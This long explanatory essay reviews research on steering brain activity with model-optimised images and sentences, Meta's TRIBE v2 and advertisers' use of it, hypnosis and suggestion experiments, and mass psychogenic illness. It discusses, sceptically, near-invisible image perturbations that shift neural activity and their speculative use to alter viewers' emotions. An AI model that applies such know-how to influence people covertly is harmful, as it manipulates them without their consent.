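Neuroscientists can search for effective pictures without testing every candidate on a viewer. They record how a brain responds to a large set of pictures and build a model that predicts its responses to new ones. A program then uses the model to evaluate candidates, and the viewer sees only the few that score highest.

A model that takes a stimulus and returns the brain activity it should produce is an encoding model. Most encoding models have two parts. A neural network that somebody has already trained for another purpose, such as labelling photographs, turns the picture into a long list of numbers. The researchers then give each number a weight, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the activity they recorded. For one small group of brain cells,

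predicted activity = w · φ(x),

where x is the picture, φ(x) the network's list of numbers and w the weights for those cells.

Because every step in the model is arithmetic, the researchers can compute the gradient of the predicted activity, just as an attacker computes the gradient of a classifier's error. They adjust the pixels until the prediction reaches the level they want, then show the picture and record again. They need the second recording because a search for extreme predictions will also find images the model gets wrong. Researchers call this cycle a closed loop because the new recordings can guide the next round.

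One of the first demonstrations came from MIT. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) worked with V4, an area partway along the chain of visual areas that recognise objects. According to MIT News, the laboratory had trained its networks on more than a million labelled images. The resulting synthetic pictures pushed the activity of chosen groups of V4 cells in monkeys beyond naturally occurring levels. The team also had some success in controlling several groups independently, although it called the method "not yet perfect". Bashivan hoped similar pictures might one day help treat depression. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the team was extending its model to the inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the chain, which sends signals to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion.

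### Steering cells in three monkeys

DiCarlo's laboratory later influenced activity in the inferotemporal cortex by making small changes to ordinary photographs instead of drawing new pictures. Gaziv, who led the study of altered animal photographs, also led this work, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*.

The team implanted two or three grids of 96 electrodes in each of three macaques. Each electrode picks up several neighbouring cells, which together count as one site. The team ran six experiments, each over two days. On the first day, a monkey looked at a dot in return for water while the researchers flashed more than 10,000 photographs, twice each. Overnight, they fitted an encoding model, based on an adversarially trained network, to about ten reliable sites and used it to compute changes to typically 50 new photographs.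 On the second day, they showed the original and altered versions in random order, usually 40 times each, and recorded from the same sites.

The goal might be to raise the activity of one site without changing the others, or to raise several in fixed proportions. With ten sites, the activity at any moment is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the goal is a direction u in that space. If a change to the photograph moves the point by Δ, then Δ · u is the distance moved in the chosen direction, and the rest of the movement is a side effect. The researchers measured distance in standard deviations of a site's response to ordinary photographs. Four standard deviations cover roughly the whole normal range of responses.

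When the goal involved several sites, the altered photographs typically moved the activity 2.7 units in the chosen direction and about 1.1 units in each of the other directions. Ten sites leave nine other directions, so the side effects combine to about 1.1 × √9, or 3.3 units. A single picture therefore moved the activity about as far off course as towards the goal. However, the side effects varied from picture to picture and partly cancelled out when averaged over many pictures. They fell to about 0.55 units per direction, while the intended push remained.

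The strongest results came from experiments on single sites. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to the photographs, and the altered versions raised its average to 514. At another site, the altered photographs produced an average of 152, near the top of its normal range of 27 to 164.

To show that they could produce almost any pattern they chose, the researchers reproduced the MIT logo in the monkeys' brain activity. They split the logo into 11 columns and used each column as a target for six dimensions of activity. When they plotted the measured changes side by side, the logo was recognisable.

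Some goals were much easier than others. The model predicted pushes of 4 to 10 units, depending on the direction, and it ranked the directions roughly correctly. In three of the four experiments behind the 2.7 figure, the researchers tested the eight directions the model rated easiest and the two it rated hardest, so an average over randomly chosen directions would probably be below 2.7. They also found it harder to reduce activity than to raise it.

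The model consistently predicted larger effects than the monkeys' brains showed. One possible reason is that each animal's visual system has peculiarities that no general network captures. Another is that one night of data is too little to determine the model's weights. The researchers tested the second explanation on a simulated monkey whose cells they took from the network itself. Even with as much data as ImageNet contains, a standard collection of over a million photographs, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was five times worse than predicted.

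An attacker would face a bigger obstacle, because every picture needs its own change. The researchers used the model to look for a single change that would push the cells in the chosen direction whatever photograph they added it to, but its predicted effect was zero on average. Computing the change for each picture took about 5,000 steps, and the change has to fit the part of the scene that the viewer is looking at. To imitate normal viewing, the team cut eight pieces out of each of 12 smartphone photographs and showed them one after another for about 180 milliseconds each. This worked nearly as well as the standard procedure, with an average push of 2.9 units against 3.2. But the researchers had fixed the order of the pieces in advance, whereas a free viewer decides where to look next. They suggest that augmented-reality glasses might one day alter a scene fast enough to keep up with the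 viewer's gaze, which a printed poster could not do.

The researchers called the changes "nearly imperceptible to the naked eye", but this was their own impression from looking at the pictures. They didn't test whether people could see the changes, or whether the monkeys perceived anything or behaved any differently.

### Pictures that raise amygdala activity

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into healthy people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood flow, which lag brain activity by several seconds, and each point in the scan averages over a very large number of cells.

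In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) fitted an encoding model to each of eight volunteers, using brain scans taken while each volunteer looked at thousands of photographs. Their search adjusts a compact description of a picture's content instead of its pixels. An image generator turns that description into a picture, so the results look like scenes and not like static. When the team targeted a region known to respond to faces, the pictures filled with faces. When they targeted a region that responds to places, the pictures showed buildings and landscapes.

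For every region tested, one volunteer's best pictures resembled each other more than they resembled other volunteers' best pictures. One volunteer's face region seemed to favour young children, and another's seemed to favour groups of adults. These preferences come from the encoding models, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier work of theirs in which pictures tailored to a person produced stronger measured responses in some visual regions than pictures made for the average viewer.

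For the amygdala, the team ran a new scanning experiment with six people whose data had not been used to build the models. Each person saw 325 images twice. The images came in five sets of 65. Three sets were real photographs, chosen for having the highest, lowest or closest to zero predicted amygdala activity. The other two sets were copies of the near-zero photographs that the program had altered to raise or lower the predicted activity.

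| Comparison of amygdala activity | Measured difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "High" photographs and near-zero photographs | Higher | 0.00000005 |
| "Low" photographs and near-zero photographs | Lower | 0.002 |
| Generated "high" images and near-zero photographs | Higher | 0.000008 |
| Generated "low" images and near-zero photographs | Lower, but not reliably | 0.088 |
| Generated "high" images and "high" photographs | None detected | 0.87 |
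| Generated "low" images and "low" photographs | None detected | 0.74 |

The program could therefore turn an unremarkable photograph into one that raised amygdala activity in new participants. However, its images did not raise activity more than well-chosen photographs from an existing collection of 72,000. The generated "high" images mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as smiles and open mouths with visible teeth, and the "low" images showed buildings and vehicles. Psychologists already knew that emotional faces activate the amygdala. The search did not find a strange pattern that affects the amygdala more strongly than faces do, and perhaps could not have found one, because the generator draws recognisable scenes.

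For the main test, the team averaged the six people's responses to each image and then compared the images. The resulting p-values are good evidence that other images of the same kind would have the same effect on these six people, but weaker evidence about everybody else. The images also affected many brain regions besides the amygdala. Of the 378 regions the team examined, 63 responded differently to both the generated and the natural "high" images than to the near-zero photographs, all in the same direction.

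### A loop that runs while the person watches

The studies described so far used images computed in advance. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used EEG to adjust the images while people watched. EEG tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it only roughly.

They did most of their tuning on simulated EEG from an encoding model. The best version's predictions correlated with real recordings at 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because EEG is noisy, even a perfect model would fall well short of 1, and their lower estimate of that ceiling was 0.39. Several such tools exist. *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves* (Dolan, 2026) describes an open-access program that predicts EEG from photographs or written text.

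In the live experiment, ten people each memorised a target picture and then looked at other pictures while the system recorded their EEG. After each round, the system compared their responses with the one it associated with the target, then picked or generated pictures intended to produce a closer match. Over ten rounds, people rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the target. The system's own similarity scores correlated with their ratings, but that analysis excluded four of the ten people because of poor recordings, and the study gives no numerical rule for the exclusions.

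The system had to work out from a person's brain responses which pictures resembled one the person had agreed to keep in mind. This is closer to reading a brain than controlling one, and it requires a cooperative participant wearing an electrode cap.

The team also tried to improve people's mood. Participants rated each picture from 0 (sad, unpleasant) to 1 (happy, pleasant), and over ten rounds the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. This time the system ignored the EEG and learned only from the ratings. The result shows that a program can use people's repeated ratings to find pictures they rate as more pleasant.

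### Sentences that drive the language network

Encoding models also work for words. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes the usual method, in which researchers replace the image network's list of numbers with a language model's internal response to a passage. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. Weighted sums of its response predict brain activity in people who read or hear the same passage, and do so better than older models that represented each word separately.

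Greta Tuckute and colleagues used this approach in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). They fitted an encoding model to people's brain responses to varied sentences, then used it to select new sentences that should strongly raise or lower activity in the language network, the brain areas that process language. The selected sentences had the predicted effect on people whose data were not used to build the model.

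The strength of the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The language network seems to work harder on sentences that are unusual but still make some sense. This is very different from influencing what a reader believes, since an awkward sentence can take effort to process without being persuasive.

### TRIBE v2 and the advertisers

Until recently, anyone who wanted an encoding model needed access to a scanner or a laboratory's data. On 26 March 2026 Meta published one that anyone can download. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a "digital twin of human neural activity". It predicts the fMRI response to video, sound and text across the whole brain.

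In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) report that Meta's model was trained on data from 25 people and tested on another 695. The publicity suggests a larger training set. Meta's announcement mentions data from more than 700 volunteers, and The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* says Meta trained the model on 720 people.

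It did well on those tests. For the dataset with the clearest recordings, its predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, which means it accounted for about 16% of the variation in that average. A typical individual's scan matched the group average only half as well as the model did, because a single scan contains so much noise. The model also reproduced classic experiments, such as those showing where the brain responds to faces, bodies and written words. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that Meta's evaluation left out some of the best-established facts about the senses, including the orderly map of the visual field in the early visual areas. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not predict behaviour.

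Marketers were interested even though Meta's licence covers only non-commercial use. A public tool called *Ad Brain Scorer* runs advertisements through TRIBE v2 and gives them seven scores. It bases its "emotional engagement" score, for instance, on the predicted activity of the insula, the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. Each of these regions is active in many situations, so activity there doesn't show that a viewer is moved, let alone tempted to buy.

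Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* quotes social media posts that offer to reveal whether the audience's brain will ignore a video "in 0.3 seconds". A model of blood flow could not do this, because the blood-flow response to a picture peaks about five seconds after the picture appears. A month after the release, Hollow Labs' *TRIBE v2* found that few people in marketing had taken it up. By October, though, the Brazilian advertising magazine Meio e Mensagem was asking in *Diferenciação em xeque* (2026) what advantage advertisers would have left if platforms offered neural pre-testing to everyone.

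### Replayed moments on YouTube

If predicted brain activity revealed what holds people's attention, it should be related to what they do. Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested this on 48 videos in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, using YouTube's data on which parts of a video viewers replay most. They ran the first minute of each video through TRIBE v2, using the weights Meta released, and reduced the prediction to one number per second, the overall strength of the response across the surface of the brain.

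Viewers often replay the opening of a video, and predicted brain activity also tends to start high and then decline, so the two curves can match whatever the video shows. After the researchers removed these trends, the average correlation between predicted activity and replays was 0.058, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The soundtrack's loudness correlated with replays about as well, at 0.040. Focusing on particular brain regions, including some that respond to rewards, did not improve the correlation.

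The researchers trained a second program to predict the replay curve from the detailed pattern of predicted brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it had not seen. A program that ignored the brain predictions and guessed the average replay curve of the other videos did just as well, so this apparent success was not evidence that the brain predictions helped. Anyone who sells a tool based on a figure like 0.47 should have to show that it does better than guessing the average.

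With 48 videos, the test could have missed a small effect. Its results rule out correlations above about 0.14, which would account for 2% of the variation in replays. The predictions also did not rank the videos by views or likes, although this is weaker evidence because all the videos were already popular. The model may have lost the relevant information because Meta trained it to predict an average person, which leaves out differences that might decide who replays what. The test also covered only the brain's outer surface, so it left out the nucleus accumbens, a deeper structure involved in reward.

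That omission matters because real scans have done better. Sahu and Pandey cite studies in which small groups of people had their brains scanned while they listened to songs or looked at crowdfunding projects. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and related areas helped to predict which songs and projects would succeed with the public. In another study, brain activity helped to predict which *New York Times* articles readers would share. So some brain signals carry information about behaviour, and a better model might capture it.

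### From a brain signal to a person

A brain signal that predicts behaviour may not cause it. People who enjoy a song may show more activity in reward areas and also buy the song, but a picture that raises the same activity for another reason would not necessarily sell anything. To show that the signal affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes too.

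In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome used tiny electric currents to stimulate groups of cells in monkeys' visual cortex that respond to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys then judged more often that a cloud of moving dots was going that way. Changing the activity of a small group of cells can therefore change a decision, at least when the decision depends on those cells and the evidence is unclear.

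It is unknown whether the altered photographs in the MIT monkey experiments would do the same. If the changes are almost invisible, cells in the last stage of the visual pathway can fire far outside their normal range while the picture looks almost the same. The researchers take this as a hint that many different patterns of activity may correspond to one perception. Other brain areas may, for example, combine the signals of so many cells that changing the activity of a few makes little difference. The researchers controlled about ten sites in a region with roughly 10 million cells, whose activity can vary in perhaps 1,000 or more independent ways. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* acknowledges that influencing a mental state might require controlling the whole population.

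The researchers also raise a more worrying possibility. The inferotemporal cortex sends signals to the amygdala and to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions. If those areas respond to differences a person cannot see, someone might be able to alter a video so that it looks normal but changes the viewer's emotional state. The researchers call this speculative and present it as an opening for beneficial uses. The amygdala experiment is the closest human evidence, but its pictures worked through visible content. Its outcome was a change in blood flow, which does not show whether the six viewers felt happier, more anxious or no different.

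The monkey experiments also could not detect a change that builds up over an hour of viewing. The recordings cover the period from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, and the researchers mixed altered and original pictures at random so that lingering effects would not distort the comparison.

A first test on people would be fairly simple. Researchers could use the forced-choice method from the Google experiments, showing people the original and altered photographs side by side and asking which one looks different, more pleasant or more threatening. The MIT team calls tests of perception, including what subjects report, an important next step.

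## Hypnosis and suggestion

Hypnosis is a procedure in which one person invites another to relax, concentrate and respond to suggestions, which are communications that lead a person to experience something as happening by itself. With words alone, and without a model of the brain or a specially made picture, hypnotists can lead some people to feel an arm grow heavy or to see colours in a grey image.

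*Hypnotic safety suggestions reduce cortisol awakening response and morning heart rate* describes a typical session, which took about 30 minutes. The hypnotist began with a standard introduction, called an induction, then suggested that there was a heavy weight in the participant's right hand. If the hand sank, the hypnotist took this as a sign that the participant was responding. Next, the participant imagined being somewhere safe, opened their eyes and wrote the letter S on a piece of paper. The hypnotist said that the feeling of safety would return whenever the participant looked at the paper. Psychologists call an instruction meant to work after the session a post-hypnotic suggestion. Participants had lower morning heart rates in daily life afterwards.

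### How responsive people are

Psychologists measure responsiveness with fixed scripts. The Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale consists of an induction and 12 suggestions, and the hypnotist gives a point for each one that works. The Harvard Group Scale adapts the method for groups, who can listen to a recording and score themselves afterwards. Some suggestions are much harder than others. Almost everyone can feel a magnetic pull between their palms, but only a minority can vividly hear a noise that isn't there, according to Palfi, Parris and colleagues, in *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*

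*Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* (Lush, Botan and colleagues, 2020) describes responsiveness to suggestion as a stable, normally distributed trait, so most people score near the middle and few at either end. On a newer 0-to-10 scale, the most responsive 15% of psychology students at the University of Sussex scored 5.35 or more, and the least responsive 15% scored 2 or less. Scores change little with age. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo retested 50 former Stanford students 25 years after their first test, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.71.

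Researchers often define "highly suggestible" as roughly the top 15% of people, and many of the experiments below tested only this group. The results of those experiments therefore apply to about one person in seven.

### Reading and the Stroop task

A person who wants to please the hypnotist can easily claim to see or feel something, but a faster reaction is harder to fake. Psychologists have therefore relied on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words and try to ignore what the words say. People name the colour more slowly when the word RED is printed in blue than when a neutral word such as SHIP is, because they can hardly avoid reading. Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference*, note that this delay, called Stroop interference, persists after long training and that offering people money reduces it by about 10 milliseconds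 at most.

In *Hypnotic Suggestion and the Modulation of Stroop Interference* (2002), Raz, Shapiro and colleagues gave 16 highly suggestible and 16 less suggestible people a post-hypnotic suggestion to attend only to the ink colour of words and not to read them. The suggestion eliminated Stroop interference in the highly suggestible group but did not significantly reduce it in the other. Several laboratories have since repeated the experiment with highly suggestible people, and on average the suggestion roughly halves the interference. The result depends on details of the test. In one experiment, the suggestion cut interference from 54 to 6 milliseconds when the next word followed quickly, but made no difference after a longer pause.

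The effect does not require hypnosis, and it depends more on how suggestible a person is than on whether they have had a hypnotic induction. In *Suggestion Reduces the Stroop Effect*, half of the highly suggestible participants had an induction and half did not, and the suggestion reduced interference in both groups. Parris and Dienes (2013) also found that the suggestion worked without an induction in highly suggestible people, but not in less suggestible ones.

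Researchers disagree about what the suggestion changes. According to *How suggestion reduces Stroop interference*, Raz and his colleagues argue that it lets people control their reading in a way they normally can't. The rival "cold control" theory holds that people respond to a suggestion deliberately without being aware that they intend to. Someone who hears an imaginary mosquito, for example, would be imagining it on purpose but experiencing the buzzing as something that happens to them. If the theory is right, hypnosis doesn't enable people to do anything they couldn't do knowingly.

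Palfi and colleagues tested this with 48 highly suggestible students, using methods they had fixed in advance. Each student did the Stroop task in three ways: normally, after a clap that activated a post-hypnotic suggestion to see the words as meaningless, and while deliberately imagining that the words were meaningless. Average interference was 100 milliseconds in the normal task, 72 with the suggestion and 68 with imagining. The students felt less in control under the suggestion, but it reduced interference no more than imagining did. Those who gained most from the suggestion also tended to gain most from imagining (correlation 0.70), which suggests that they were doing the same thing both times.

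In the team's pilot study of 30 students, however, the suggestion cut interference from 60 to 26 milliseconds, while deliberate imagination cut it only to 51. The researchers then reworded the request to make it clearer that people could do on purpose what they had done under hypnosis. The later study is better evidence because it was larger and planned in advance, but the difference between the results may mean that people use this ability fully only when someone convinces them they have it.

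The words did not vanish under the suggestion. The students still reported that the meaning was completely clear 54% of the time, compared with 84% normally. An analysis of response times, *Application of the ex-Gaussian function to the effect of the word blindness*, also concluded that the suggestion does not make people blind to words.

People might be reducing interference by looking away or blurring their vision. When Palfi and colleagues asked volunteers to do this, interference fell substantially. But the volunteers named the colours of mismatched words no faster, whereas highly suggestible people name them faster after the suggestion. The suggestion also still worked when Raz's team gave people eye drops that hinder refocusing. So neither strategy seems to explain the effect, and nobody has established what does.

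### Colours in a grey picture

Experiments with colour test more directly whether suggestion alters perception. Kosslyn and colleagues screened 125 people and chose eight who were very responsive to hypnosis and said they could add colour to a grey pattern or remove it from a coloured one. A scanner measured their brain blood flow while they did this, with and without hypnosis. In the right half of the brain, activity in a colour-processing area followed the colours people were told to see, whatever was on the screen and whether or not they were hypnotised. In the left half, it did so only under hypnosis. The researchers concluded that hypnosis is more than role-playing.

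The scans are good evidence that these people were not just saying what the experimenter wanted to hear. They are weaker evidence for a special power of hypnosis, because people were told to actively change the picture under hypnosis, but only to remember and visualise its other version without it. Palfi and colleagues object that these instructions did not encourage people to try equally hard in both conditions, and that nobody measured what the participants expected.

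Later experiments gave the same colour suggestions with and without a hypnotic induction. *Suggested visual hallucinations in and out of hypnosis* (Mazzoni, Rotriquenz and colleagues, 2009) tested 30 highly suggestible students and eight less suggestible ones. Only the highly suggestible students reported altered colours, about equally in both conditions. In the brain-scanning study *Suggested visual hallucination without hypnosis enhances activity in visual areas*, highly suggestible people also responded to the suggestions in both conditions, slightly better with hypnosis, and activity changed in several visual areas.

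People in such scanning studies had around 30 seconds to build up the colour, which leaves time for ordinary imagination. *A Preconscious Neural Mechanism of Hypnotically Altered Colors* (Koivisto, Kirjanen and colleagues, 2013) tested two highly suggestible people, who saw shapes flashed on a screen after receiving post-hypnotic suggestions such as "all the squares are blue". One of them consistently reported the suggested colours, and her brain activity changed 70 to 120 milliseconds after the shape appeared, very early for a deliberate effort. The change did not occur when she only pretended. In *Synaesthesia-type associations and perceptual changes induced by hypnotic suggestion*, two of four highly suggestible people reported seeing suggested colours, and their eye movements fitted their reports. A few people probably do see what the hypnotist describes, but the best evidence comes from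 single cases, and not even all highly suggestible people can do it.

### Suggestion without a hypnotist

Lush and colleagues argue that suggestion also partly explains some effects that psychologists usually attribute to the senses. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's own hidden hand at the same time, and many people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. In mirror synaesthesia, people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. In samples of 156, 404 and 353 people, those who responded more to hypnotic suggestions also reported more of these experiences. The links were about as strong as those between a person's overall responsiveness and their response to a single item on a hypnosis scale.

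The researchers think the set-up works as a suggestion. A participant who sees a rubber hand and a paintbrush can guess what the experimenter hopes for, and a responsive person may then produce the feeling without noticing that they intend to. Ehrsson and colleagues reanalysed the data and replied that the rubber hand illusion comes mainly from how the brain combines sight and touch. Lush and Seth (2022), in *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, maintain only that suggestion probably accounts for part of what people report.

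The dispute affects any claim that a stimulus makes people feel something, because the feeling may come from what they expect. Expectation can also spread symptoms of illness through a group.

### The snake and the acid

Hypnotised people often say that they could not resist. Whether a hypnotist can really make them act against their will is an old question. It also interested the CIA, which funded the American psychiatrist Martin Orne through its mind-control programme, MKUltra, but did not direct his research.

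Two experiments seemed to show that hypnotised people could be made to endanger themselves or harm others. In 1939 Rowland asked hypnotised people to pick up a live rattlesnake behind invisible glass and to throw acid at an assistant. Three of the four people asked to pick up the snake tried to grasp it, and both of those asked to throw the acid did so. Of 42 other people he asked to pick up the snake, all but one were frightened and would not go near the box. In 1952 Young reported similar results, with seven of eight hypnotised people complying.

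Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, noticed that neither researcher had put the same pressure on the people who were not hypnotised. They repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with six students who responded very strongly to hypnosis and six who had not responded at all in at least two long sessions. They told the second group to fool the hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotised. The hypnotist did not know who was pretending, so he treated everyone alike.

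He told each student to pick up a red-bellied black snake, one of Australia's most venomous, and silently lowered a glass screen in time to stop their hand. He then poured fuming nitric acid over a coin, let the student watch the coin dissolve for about a minute and told them to take it out with bare fingers. While he washed the student's hand, the experimenters swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour, and he told the student to throw it in an assistant's face.

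Five of the six hypnotised students did every task. The sixth was so upset by a harmless lizard shown earlier that the experiment could not continue. All six people pretending to be hypnotised attempted every task. Another six were neither hypnotised nor pretending, and the experimenter acted as though he expected them to comply. Five of them attempted both acid tasks, but two of those five refused to touch the snake. When he acted as though he expected a refusal, three of six reached for the snake and only one attempted the acid tasks.

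Nearly all the students who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe because they trusted responsible scientists not to let anyone get hurt. They assumed that someone had removed the snake's venom, that the liquid was not really acid or that the assistant would duck. Members of the university's staff, who were not taking part in an experiment, refused even to take the coin out of the acid, and pressure did not change their minds.

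Everyone who pretended to be hypnotised complied, so the experiment could not have detected any extra effect of hypnosis and does not show that hypnosis is powerless. The hypnotised students who came back the next day generally refused the same tasks when awake, and said that under hypnosis they had felt more passive and less concerned about the consequences. But the experimenter had also signalled that he didn't necessarily expect them to agree, so the two days are not a fair comparison. Orne and Evans draw no conclusion about whether hypnosis can make people do harm. They doubt that a laboratory can settle the question, because participants will do almost anything an experimenter could safely ask. In earlier tests at Orne's laboratory, people added up rows of random numbers and tore each finished page into at least 32 pieces, and kept going until the experimenters gave up.

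### Abuse by hypnotists

The evidence from outside the laboratory is no clearer. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, reviewed experiments and criminal cases and found them contradictory and inconclusive. In one of the best-known cases, Palle Hardrup shot two people dead during a bank robbery in Copenhagen in 1951. A court convicted Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, who had met Hardrup in prison and had great influence over him, of instigating the crime, partly through hypnosis. Hardrup later said that he had made up the story about hypnosis.

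Sexual abuse is better documented. In 2016 an Ohio court sentenced a divorce lawyer to 12 years in prison for crimes against clients he had hypnotised. One client went to the police after noticing that she could not remember parts of their meetings, and the police then recorded one. The women had come to him for legal help, met him in private and had reason to trust him. Hypnosis may have made the abuse easier to commit and harder to remember, but nobody can say how much of it he could have committed without hypnosis. Doctors, priests and teachers have used similar trust to abuse people without hypnosis.

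A hypnotist might also mislead people instead of overpowering them. Rowland told two of his participants, both chosen because they responded deeply to hypnosis, that the snake was a coil of rope. One reached for it, but the other came out of hypnosis and refused to go on.

### Broadcasts, recordings and apps

Broadcasting rules treat hypnosis as something that can happen through a screen. Ofcom's *Broadcasting Code* (2019) forbids British broadcasters to transmit a hypnotist's full verbal routine or to show the hypnotist performing it straight to the camera. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) allows parts of a routine to set the scene, but not parts that may lead viewers to believe that someone is influencing them. Mind Hacks' *Why you'll never see hypnosis on TV hopefully* (2009) reports that an Australian regulator reprimanded Channel Nine for showing a hypnosis session, and says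 that hypnosis works perfectly well over television or radio.

That is plausible, since the Harvard scale can be given by recording. But a viewer has to relax, concentrate and follow the instructions, and can stop at any time. The rules make sense as protection for responsive viewers who follow along, perhaps without meaning to, but they are not evidence that a broadcast can hypnotise someone who resists.

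Recordings can also help patients. Epocrates' *Does self-administered hypnosis help relieve hot flashes?* (2025) summarises a 12-week trial in which women used either self-administered hypnosis or a sham version that played white noise. Hot flash scores, which combine frequency and severity, fell by at least half in 60.4% of the hypnosis group and 42.2% of the sham group. On these figures, hypnosis produced this improvement in about one woman in five or six, while many others improved as much with the sham.

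A trial published in July 2026 assigned 230 people with irritable bowel syndrome to 12 weeks of hypnotherapy in person, hypnotherapy through a smartphone app or online education about the condition, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *Smartphone hypnotherapy misses noninferiority threshold in IBS trial*. The researchers aimed to show that the app was at most slightly worse than the therapist, but could not. They still think it could help people who cannot easily see a therapist, as Medical Dialogues' *Smartphone-Based Self-Guided Hypnotherapy Shows Promise for IBS Pain Relief* reports. The editorial *Clinical hypnosis* suggests that hypnosis in virtual reality has had only limited effects because the relationship with the therapist is so important.

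No published trial appears to have tested hypnosis delivered by a language model. Unlike a recording, a language model could adjust its suggestions to what the listener says, as a therapist does, but nobody knows whether that would make it as effective as a therapist.

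## Illness that spreads by watching and hearing

Expectation can shape what people feel under hypnosis, and it can also make groups of people ill. In mass psychogenic illness, also called mass sociogenic illness, real symptoms spread through a group without a physical cause. People develop the symptoms after seeing or hearing about others who have them, so no specially designed image or sound is needed.

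### The later Pokémon cases

Radford and Bartholomew think illness spread this way in Japan in the days after the Pokémon broadcast. They accept that the flashing scene caused some seizures on the first evening. In *The Pokémon Panic of 1997*, Radford (2012) cites the fire service's count of 618 children who had gone to hospital by 7:30 pm, about 40 minutes after the scene. According to Hatakeyama and Kubo, the first news report came at 8 pm, so news coverage cannot have caused those cases.

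The much larger total of about 12,000 appeared later. In Live Science's *Cartoon Seizures*, Radford writes that the number of reported illnesses rose by more than 10,000 after children heard about the attacks at school the next day. He adds that headaches, dizziness and vomiting are more typical of mass psychogenic illness than of seizures, and that photosensitive epilepsy is far too rare to explain thousands of cases. He told Vice that playground talk gave the illness a chance to spread.

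The timeline is weaker evidence than it seems. Radford and Bartholomew, quoted in GGRecon's *Experts explain the infamous Pokemon episode that hospitalised thousands*, describe a rise in reports of children who had fallen ill two days earlier. Reports could therefore have risen because schools and journalists had started asking. Even the count of hospital cases took time to reach the public, and TV Tokyo was still reporting about 200 in its 11 pm bulletin.

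Surveys of ordinary children also found much higher rates of illness than the total of 12,000 implies, about 0.35% of the 3.45 million children who were watching. The official researchers surveyed 9,209 people aged 6 to 18, of whom 4,026 had watched, and found symptoms in over 10% of the viewers. The blog Japan Powered summarises a survey of 32,083 primary school pupils in Fukuoka, taken six days after the broadcast. About half had watched, and 1,002 reported minor symptoms, or roughly 6% of the viewers, while only one had convulsions.

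These surveys do not show that the cartoon caused the complaints. By the time anyone asked, every child in Japan had probably heard that Pokémon made people ill, and children get headaches on ordinary evenings too. If 2% of the audience would have had a headache or felt sick that night anyway, that would be 69,000 children. To separate these cases from the rest, researchers would need to know how many children who had not watched felt ill that evening, and these surveys don't include that figure.

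The flicker may also have made some children feel sick without causing a seizure. In the clinic survey *Patient background of the Pokemon phenomenon*, 14 of the 30 affected children fell ill during the programme or straight after it, before they could have heard that anyone else was ill, and the other 16 fell ill later. In a further survey, the same doctors found that affected children were more likely to have sat close to the screen in a dim room and to have concentrated on the programme. A physical effect of the flicker would produce this pattern, but the children's attention might also produce it.

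It is also unclear whether news programmes set off new seizures by replaying the scene, as Reuters and CNN reported at the time. The fan site Dogasu's Backpack's *"Cyber Soldier Porygon" Rumor Guide* found that every surviving Japanese bulletin it could locate showed the scene only as still images. The guide also mentions a 42-year-old man and a 15-year-old boy who lost consciousness while watching a recording of the episode. Many families had taped it, so some of the later cases may have had the same physical cause as the first.

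Anxiety probably caused some of the 12,000 illnesses and led children to blame the cartoon for others, but nobody can say how many. "Mass hysteria" is therefore too confident a label for all of them.

### The tics of a YouTube performer

The evidence for copying is better in an outbreak that began in Germany in 2019. Tics are sudden, repeated movements or sounds. People with Tourette syndrome have both kinds for years, usually from childhood. In February 2019 Jan Zimmermann, a young German with a Tourette diagnosis, launched *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the brain"), a YouTube channel about his condition. It reached a million subscribers in less than three months. In his videos he shouts insults and odd words such as the German for "candy floss", often in a changed voice, and he calls his condition "Gisela".

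That May, the Tourette clinic at Hannover Medical School began to see patients with very similar symptoms. By September 2021 it had diagnosed 44. Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022) studied 32 of them in detail in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*. They concluded that the symptoms were functional, meaning that they come from how the nervous system is working and not from damage or a disease such as epilepsy. Patients experience such symptoms as involuntary. The team called the outbreak the first known mass illness to spread only through social media, since earlier ones had involved people who met face to face.

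All 32 patients had watched Zimmermann's channel, and all had fallen ill after its launch. Seventeen had given their condition an old-fashioned German name, such as Günter or Helga, and 17 changed the pitch of their voice when they called out. Seven shouted the German word for French fries. Zimmermann says his mother's presence makes his symptoms worse, and 13 patients said the same about their parents.

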